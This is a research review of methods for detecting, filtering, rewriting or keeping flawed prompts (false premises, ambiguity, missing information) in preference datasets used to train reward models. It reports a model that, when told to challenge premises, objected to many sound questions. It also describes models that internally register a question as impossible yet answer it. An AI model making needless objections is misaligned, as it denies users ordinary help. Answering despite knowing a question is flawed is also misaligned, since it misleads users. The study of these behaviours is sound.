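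When asked whether a question's premise was sound, four of the models scored 0.64 to 0.67. The fifth approved nearly every question and scored 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. Telling a model to point out false assumptions led to too many objections instead. Without that instruction, Llama-3.1-8B objected to none of 120 false premises. With it, the model objected to 74% of them, but also to 57% of 120 sound questions. One of its objections was that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, isn't an antibiotic.

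Wagner then gave the instruction only for the 35% of questions that the probe rated as most suspect. The model now objected to 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. This is a clear improvement, but half of the test questions had false premises. If only 50 of the 1,000 prompts in a preference dataset had false premises, the model would, at the same rates, object to 21 of them and to 133 sound prompts, so only about one objection in seven would be justified. The objections could give people a useful shortlist to check, but they would be a poor basis for deleting prompts automatically.

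Probes can also detect ambiguity and missing information. *TIPS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treated the hidden states of a question's words as a cloud of points and described its shape with seven numbers. Some measure the distances at which clusters of points merge, and others measure loops in the cloud. A classifier used these numbers to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. Across eight open models, its average macro-F1, which weights rare and common categories equally, was 78.6%, compared with 75.5% for the best existing method.

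The method did much worse on another benchmark, scoring 39.4% at sorting questions into nine categories. Random guessing would score about 11% if the categories were equally common. A method like this can often detect a problem in a question without identifying which one it is. An annotator would still need to know whether the best reply should ask for the dog's weight or name both capitals.

### Recognising an impossible question but answering it

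A model can have an internal signal that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) studied mathematics and code prompts that break a formal rule. One asks for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, but a model may answer 0. Du and Hu compared such prompts with similar answerable ones, using 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

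They looked for a direction in the hidden state that separates answerable prompts from impossible ones. They first removed the main differences among the answerable prompts, such as topic and format, then subtracted the average hidden state of the answerable prompts from that of the impossible ones. A new prompt's score depends on how closely its hidden state points in this direction. This direction alone separated the two groups with an average AUROC of 0.939, before the model generated any text.

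The signal seems to reflect more than difficulty. In a control test, the method separated impossible prompts from answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.96, but hard prompts from easy ones with only 0.61. This is encouraging because confidence and disagreement both tend to be poor at distinguishing flawed questions from hard ones. Length may still explain some of the result, since the AUROC was 0.80 on a set of school mathematics problems matched for length.

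Arditi and others had found that refusals of harmful requests depend largely on one direction in a model's hidden state. Du and Hu used this finding to study why models answer impossible questions instead of declining them. If models declined both kinds of request in the same way, the direction for impossible questions should be similar to the one for harmful requests. The average cosine similarity between them was only 0.087, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions were also nearly unrelated in models that hadn't yet gone through instruction training, so this training probably didn't cause the separation.

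Du and Hu conclude that the models have the information they need to abstain but that it doesn't reach the mechanism for refusing. The low similarity is only weak evidence for this, because harmful requests and impossible sums differ in many ways. A better test was to change the model's hidden state as it wrote. Adding the impossibility direction made Mistral-7B more likely to treat answerable prompts as invalid, and subtracting it made the model more likely to answer impossible ones. The effects were 33 to 44 percentage points larger than with a random direction. Other models responded less consistently, and strong changes often made their output break down. Language models also did most of the classifying of outputs, and people checked only some of it.

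The finding may not extend to other kinds of flawed question. When the researchers applied the method to questions with false premises from FalseQA, the AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.90. For the dataset of questions with missing information, they couldn't reliably test whether subtracting the direction made models answer, because the models almost never abstained in the first place.

If AI annotators have the same problem, an annotator could have an internal signal that a question is impossible and still mark a direct answer as better. A dataset builder who can inspect the annotator's hidden states might then detect a flaw that the label doesn't show. But neither Wagner nor Du and Hu tested models that were comparing answers, and all the models they tested are small by current standards.

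### What each method needs

A builder could combine these methods by running a cheap one on every prompt and having people read only the prompts it flags. The dollar figures in the table come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* and Lee and colleagues. They exclude setup costs.

| Method | Input | Cost | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with notes and search | Prompt, both answers and notes | $0.10 to $0.70 and 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair | Discards vague prompts that could work with better answers |
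| Disagreement among annotators | Several human labels per pair | Cost of one label times the number of annotators | Flags matters of taste and misses shared misconceptions |
| Votes by public reward models | Labelled pairs | Two scores per pair from each model | Treats a bias that the models share as the truth |
| Preference strength | The labelled dataset itself | Training and running about ten reward models | Learns the annotator's consistent errors |
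| Comparison with a reference answer | Several scored answers per prompt | About $0.005 per prompt | Flags hard but sound questions |
| Answer confidence | Prompt and the model's word probabilities | One generated answer per prompt | Confuses hard questions with unanswerable ones |
| Instruction to challenge false premises | Prompt | One generated answer per prompt | Objects to sound questions |
| Probe | Prompt, an open model's hidden states and labelled examples | One pass over each prompt, after training the probe | Learns the wording or topic of its training questions |

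## Is it better to remove flawed questions, rewrite them or keep them?

A dataset builder who finds a flawed question can delete it, rewrite it to make sense, or keep it and make sure the better answer is labelled as preferred. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 compare some of these options by training policies, mostly with DPO, and scoring the policies' answers. None trains a separate reward model on the cleaned data, so they offer only indirect evidence of what a reward model would learn.

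### Judging a prompt by its answers

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P.*, assume that a model has to guess when a prompt is unclear or incomplete, so its answers should vary a lot and the worst of them should be very poor. Their method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences, therefore filters prompts using only the preference pair, not the prompt's wording.

They tested it on 20,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and an existing reward model called ArmoRM scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one. In the best version of the filter, a prompt stayed in the data only if it met three conditions:

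- The rejected answer's reward was above the median for the dataset.
- The rejected answer was longer than the median.
- The gap between the two rewards was smaller than the median.

This removed 77% of the prompts. The researchers then trained policies with DPO and tested them on AlpacaEval 2. In this test, an AI judge compares a policy's answers to 805 prompts with an older GPT-4 model's answers. The table gives the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

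| Prompts | Policy | Who labelled the pairs | Prompts kept | Win rate, all prompts | Win rate, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Llama 3.1 8B | ArmoRM | 4,538 of 20,000 | 48.4% | 57.8% |
| WildChat | Llama 3.3 70B | ArmoRM | 17,725 of 40,000 | 54.3% | 67.7% |
| WildChat | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B | 5,999 of 16,837 | 40.1% | 44.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.1 8B | People | 5,081 of 10,161 | 25.2% | 34.6% |

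Part of the explanation could be that the worst of 64 answers makes a poor training example, whatever the prompt. To test this, the researchers kept all 20,000 prompts but replaced the worst answer with one from the 25th percentile. The win rate was 48.2%, no better than before, so the choice of prompts seems to matter.

Asking a language model to read the prompts worked less well. Llama 3.1 405B picked out 4,299 prompts it considered useful, and the resulting policy won 45.5% of the time, less than with no filtering. (It did beat the unfiltered version on two other benchmarks.)

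GPT-4 Turbo rated about 32% of the original WildChat prompts as low quality and none of those that passed the filter. The rejected prompts included fragments of stories, film scripts and code with no request attached. Filtering by reward gap contributed little to this improvement. Used alone, it left 26.5% of prompts rated low quality, and adding it to the other two conditions raised the win rate only from 57.1% to 57.8%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that prompts with large gaps, many of them technical questions, aren't necessarily bad.

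The length condition also removes many sound questions. The minimum was 1,878, apparently in characters, so even the worst answer had to run to around 300 words, and no question with a one-line answer could pass. On HelpSteer2, the best version of the filter used only this condition, so some of the gain may come from training on prompts that call for detailed answers. However, the policy's average answer on AlpacaEval became slightly shorter, so it didn't simply learn to write more.

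The filter could also keep a prompt with a false premise when no answer corrects it. For example, a prompt might ask why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the same-sex marriage decision, and the model might write 64 long, fluent explanations of a dissent that never happened. If ArmoRM gives them all high rewards, the prompt passes. But if one answer is a short correction with a low reward, it becomes the rejected answer and the prompt fails. If the correction gets a very high reward, the gap between it and the rejected answer may be too large for the prompt to pass. Like the "sorry" rule in Evol-Instruct, the filter would tend to keep the false premises that models fail to correct.

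The same filter helped with machine-written prompts. Following the Self-Instruct method, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 20,000 new prompts from eight WildChat examples at a time. Policies trained on these had a 49.1% win rate. Taking the examples from the filtered set raised the win rate to 53.6%, and filtering the new prompts as well raised it to 60.2%. The conditions on the rejected answer's reward and length kept 34% of users' prompts, 81% of the prompts written from unfiltered examples and 94% of those written from filtered ones. That may mean the model wrote fewer flawed prompts than users did, or only that it tended to ask for long answers.

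### Keeping prompts with similar scores

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) grouped instructions by a simpler signal, the variance in their answers' scores. They took instructions from ShareGPT and UltraFeedback, collected five answers to each, and had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score every answer from 0 to 9. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO on each group. Instructions with a variance of at most 1.5 gave the best results.

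For comparison, the researchers had two language models rate each instruction for clarity, specificity and coherence, and kept those with top marks from both. Using the low-variance instructions instead gave an average benchmark score 2.2 points higher. The gain was smaller in another experiment that added one improvement at a time. After the researchers had improved the scoring and the choice of answers, selecting low-variance instructions raised the average from 44.61 to 45.68.

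The effect on flawed questions depends on the annotator. The scores in this table are made up, but the variances follow from them.

| Question and answers | Scores | Variance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound question, five decent answers | 7, 7, 8, 6, 8 | 0.56 | Kept |
| False premise, one correction, annotator notices | 3, 3, 3, 3, 9 | 5.76 | Dropped |
| False premise, one correction, annotator doesn't notice | 8, 8, 8, 8, 6 | 0.64 | Kept |
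| Needle in the monkey's ear, five invented lengths | 2, 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.24 | Kept |

The rule drops the false-premise question when the annotator would have labelled it correctly and keeps it when the label would be wrong. He and colleagues also recommend pairs whose chosen answer scores at least 8 and leads the rejected answer by 2 or 3 points. The minimum score would remove the needle question, and there is good evidence for it. In their results, pairs whose chosen answer scored 8 or more beat pairs whose chosen answer scored 6 or less by 9.35 points. But in the third row, a pair that scores 8 for accepting the false premise and 6 for correcting it meets both recommendations.

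### Removing pairs or flipping their labels

A builder can also keep a suspect pair and swap its chosen and rejected answers. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared swapping with removal in PrefCleanBench, a benchmark of 13 methods for cleaning preference data. They cleaned four datasets with each method, trained Llama-3-8B policies with DPO, and scored the policies' answers with a reward model that was not used in the cleaning.

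In the most successful method, six public reward models scored both answers in each pair, and the researchers removed the pair if more than half of the models scored the rejected answer higher. The table compares removing these pairs with swapping their chosen and rejected labels. Higher rewards are better, but they can only be compared within a row.

| Dataset | Labelled by | No cleaning | Removed | Flipped |
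|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | People | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language model | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing flagged pairs produced a higher average reward than flipping their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons, which covered five ways of flagging pairs on each of the four datasets. Two of the four exceptions involved pairs on which all six reward models disagreed with the label. Unanimous disagreement is probably a better sign of a simple labelling mistake, which flipping can fix. Source-Aware Cleaning, an earlier method, follows the same reasoning and flips only unanimous cases.

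Yeh and Li also read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 it had kept. The kept prompts tended to contain a clear request. Many of the flagged ones were greetings, vague questions or requests that lacked necessary material, such as a request for a list of product descriptions with no product data. Answers to these were usually generic or made up, so swapping them achieved nothing. Yeh and Li give no count, but this is fairly direct evidence that flawed questions end up among the pairs with doubtful labels.

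The results are weakest for UltraFeedback, the only one of the four datasets that a language model labelled alone. Only three of the 13 methods raised the average reward above that of the uncleaned version. Majority-vote removal was one of them, but it slightly lowered the reward when the researchers repeated it with Mistral-7B and phi-2. For every method, GPT-4o rated the answers from the cleaned version as at least as good as those from the uncleaned version more than 50% of the time. That figure includes ties, so it doesn't show that the cleaned version was better.

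### Rewriting the question

Lee and colleagues, who found the question about the monkey's ear, propose repairing weak instructions before anyone labels the answers. Their 2026 study used 32,000 instructions from UltraFeedback and put each through the following loop:

1. The policy writes two answers, and ArmoRM scores both.
2. If the lower score is at least 0.13, the instruction stays as it is.
3. Otherwise, GPT-4o rates the instruction from 1 to 5 on seven rubrics and adds a short comment on each.
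4. GPT-4o rewrites the instruction in light of the comments, with orders to preserve its intent.
5. The policy answers the new version, and the loop repeats up to three times.

The seven rubrics are clarity, specificity, completeness, safety, answerability, conciseness and format consistency. Completeness measures whether the instruction contains all the information it needs, so it should catch the question that leaves out the dog's weight. Answerability measures whether a reasonable answer exists, so it should catch the question about the needle. No rubric covers whether the premise is true, although a false premise might lower the answerability score.

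ArmoRM then labelled the final pairs, and the researchers trained policies on them. With Llama-3-8B and DPO, the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rose from 11.90% with the original instructions to 18.78% with the rewritten ones. With Mistral-7B it rose from 12.95% to 14.60%. Rewriting cost about $0.0026 per instruction.

The researchers repeated the Llama experiment in several ways, and the size of the gain varied a lot.

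| Rewriter | Model that selects instructions | Model that labels pairs | DPO, original to rewritten | SimPO, original to rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ArmoRM | ArmoRM | 11.90% to 18.78% | 15.90% to 20.30% |
| GPT-4o | ArmoRM | OpenAssistant model | 11.71% to 13.86% | 12.32% to 13.31% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAssistant model | OpenAssistant model | 16.56% to 17.20% | 8.07% to 13.84% |
| Llama-3-8B trained on GPT-4o's rewrites | ArmoRM | ArmoRM | 17.59% to 19.00% | 14.92% to 17.07% |

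Rewriting helped in every row. But a DPO policy trained on the original data scored 11.90% in the first row and 17.59% in the last, although ArmoRM labelled the data in both cases and the researchers describe the settings as the same. That 5.7-point difference involves no rewriting and is nearly as large as the headline gain, so the first row probably overstates what rewriting achieves.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from repairing flaws. In a separate test, GPT-4o rewrote every instruction once, whether or not the instruction needed it. The win rate reached 19.54% with the rubrics and 16.23% without them, so general rewriting by a strong model accounts for more than half of the improvement. In the rubric version, the correlation between an instruction's gain on a rubric and its gain in reward was at most 0.09 for any rubric and slightly negative for completeness.

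The results were mixed in online training, where the policy keeps generating new answers and learning from them. The researchers rewrote all the instructions once before each of three rounds and tried three ways of labelling the pairs. The length-controlled win rate rose by only 0.3 to 0.7 points. On Evol-Instruct, a benchmark of difficult instructions, the win rate rose by 5.3 points with one labelling method, stayed the same with another and fell by 2.7 points with the third. Some policies trained on rewritten instructions were worse at following strict output formats. When asked to list the people, organisations and places in a news article, one also listed "job opportunities" and "sustainable future".

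To check whether rewriting had changed the intent of the questions, Lee and colleagues had three people compare each of 60 rewrites with its original. The judges considered the intent unchanged in 66.7% of cases and slightly changed in 21.7%, and the paper counts both groups in the 88.4% it reports as preserving the core task. Another 8.3% had changed substantially, and the judges reached no majority on the rest. With 60 examples, the 88.4% could be off by about eight points.

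Rewriting is most likely to change the flawed questions. "How to use corkscrew to chop the vegetables?" became an instruction to chop carrots, onions and peppers safely with a knife. The question about the monkey's ear became a request for the typical length of needles that vets use on monkeys' ears. Both new versions are much easier to answer well. But the data no longer includes the user's mistaken belief that a corkscrew would work, so there is no chance to reward a reply that corrects it.

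### Why R.I.P. fails in the rewriting study

Lee and colleagues also tested the R.I.P. filter in their main Llama experiment. The model trained on the filtered data had a win rate of 8.63%, lower than the 11.90% it reached with unfiltered data, and compared with 7.15% before preference training. In the original R.I.P. paper, the filter had raised the win rate by more than nine points.

Having less data is a likely reason. Every method that removed prompts did worse than using the full dataset in this comparison. A simple reward filter reached 9.00% on the original instructions and 10.09% on the rewritten ones, far below the 18.78% from using all of the rewritten data. Lee and colleagues don't report how many prompts R.I.P. kept or compare it with a random subset of the same size, so readers can't separate the effect of choosing the wrong prompts from that of having fewer.

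The starting policies also differed. Yu and colleagues began with a model that Meta had already tuned for chat and that won 20.9% of its comparisons before any further training. A small set was enough for that model, as increasing the filtered prompts from 4,538 to 20,000 raised the win rate by less than a point. The policy in the rewriting study had learned only from example answers and may have needed many more training comparisons.

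The prompts also differ between the datasets. WildChat contains raw user messages, and GPT-4 Turbo rated about a third of them low quality, so a harsh filter has many poor prompts to remove. UltraFeedback draws on more carefully chosen sources. About a third of its prompts come from FLAN, where many tasks have short answers. If the researchers applied a length limit like the original one, it would have removed many good questions.

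R.I.P. also works better with more answers per prompt. In its paper, the improvement on a validation set was about 40% smaller with eight answers than with 64. The refinement loop generates only two, so a low reward for the worse one may reflect chance more than a bad prompt, although the HelpSteer2 experiment shows that two can be enough.

Both papers use ArmoRM to select prompts and label pairs, so this doesn't explain why R.I.P. did badly in one and well in the other. It may explain part of the gain from rewriting, because the loop keeps changing an instruction until ArmoRM scores the answers highly, then trains the policy on pairs labelled by ArmoRM. When a different model labelled the pairs, the gain under DPO fell from 6.9 points to 2.2. In a small check on 30 examples, human judgements matched ArmoRM's 77% of the time on which instructions needed rewriting and 71% of the time on which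 answer was better.

Heavy filtering looks reasonable for a large pool of raw user messages but risky for a smaller, already curated dataset, so the conflict doesn't show that either method is wrong.

### The case for keeping flawed questions

Deleting every question with a false premise, or rewriting it so that the premise is true, removes the pairs in which a correction is preferred to a false answer. A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss learns from those pairs to score the correction higher. Without them, it has to score corrections using what it learned from ordinary questions, where the direct answer is usually preferred.

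R.I.P. shows how this can happen with another kind of abstention. GPT-4 refused to answer about 12% of the WildChat prompts, for safety reasons, in at least one of three attempts. The filter removed all of these prompts because refusals are short and get low rewards. Yu and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it may be one if other data teaches the policy when to refuse. Otherwise, the policy gets no training in refusing. They didn't measure the effect on safety, but they recommend that future work do so.

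The benchmarks in these studies wouldn't reveal such a loss because they mostly contain ordinary requests. A policy could improve on all of them while becoming more likely to accept false premises. Abstain-R1's experiments with a rule-based reward suggest this can happen, since the version trained only on answerable questions answered nearly all the unanswerable ones. But nobody appears to have compared how reward models score corrections when trained with and without correctly labelled flawed questions. The case for keeping flawed questions is therefore based on reasoning about how the training works rather than on an experimental result.

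Keeping a question is useful only if one of its answers is good. Both answers in the needle pair invent a length, so a reward model learns nothing useful from it, and neither flipping the label nor using a noise-corrected loss can add a better answer. Someone has to write a reply that, for example, points out that the message contains no needle or monkey and asks for the missing picture or text. Skywork's annotators discarded pairs they couldn't decide, which takes less work but loses the prompt.

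The dataset also needs sound questions on which a needless objection loses. Suppose it has 50 false-premise pairs, of which the correction wins 40, and 10 pairs with sound questions, where the answer that objects always loses. Objections then win 40 of 60 comparisons, and a reward model that can't detect false premises would learn to add ln(40 / 20) = 0.69 to the score of any answer that objects. With 50 sound pairs instead of 10, objections win only 40 of 100, and the bonus becomes a penalty of 0.41. To do well on both groups, the reward model has to detect whether the premise is true.

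Detection mistakes do more harm when a builder keeps flagged questions than when they remove them. If false premises are rare, most of the questions that a method like Wagner's flags will be sound. Deleting these sound questions wastes them, but keeping them and marking the objection as chosen adds wrong labels that all favour needless objections. A builder who can't afford to have people check the flagged questions should probably delete them.

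The best treatment for a confirmed flaw depends on where the flaw came from. If a length limit cut off the passage that a question refers to, the user's original question was complete, and the builder should restore the passage or drop the prompt. The builder can also drop a fragment of a film script with no request, unless the policy needs training in asking what the user wants. But if users do ask about corkscrews and Justice Ginsburg's dissent, the policy will receive similar questions after release, and the reward model should score good replies to them highly.

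A builder could keep a flawed question and add its rewrite as a second prompt. The corkscrew question would stay, with a reply that says to use a knife as the chosen answer, alongside the rewritten question about chopping with a knife. The two would work much like the matched questions in FalseQA, which differ only in their premise. Each rewrite costs $0.0026, and most of the cost would come from checking that the original has a good answer and the right label.
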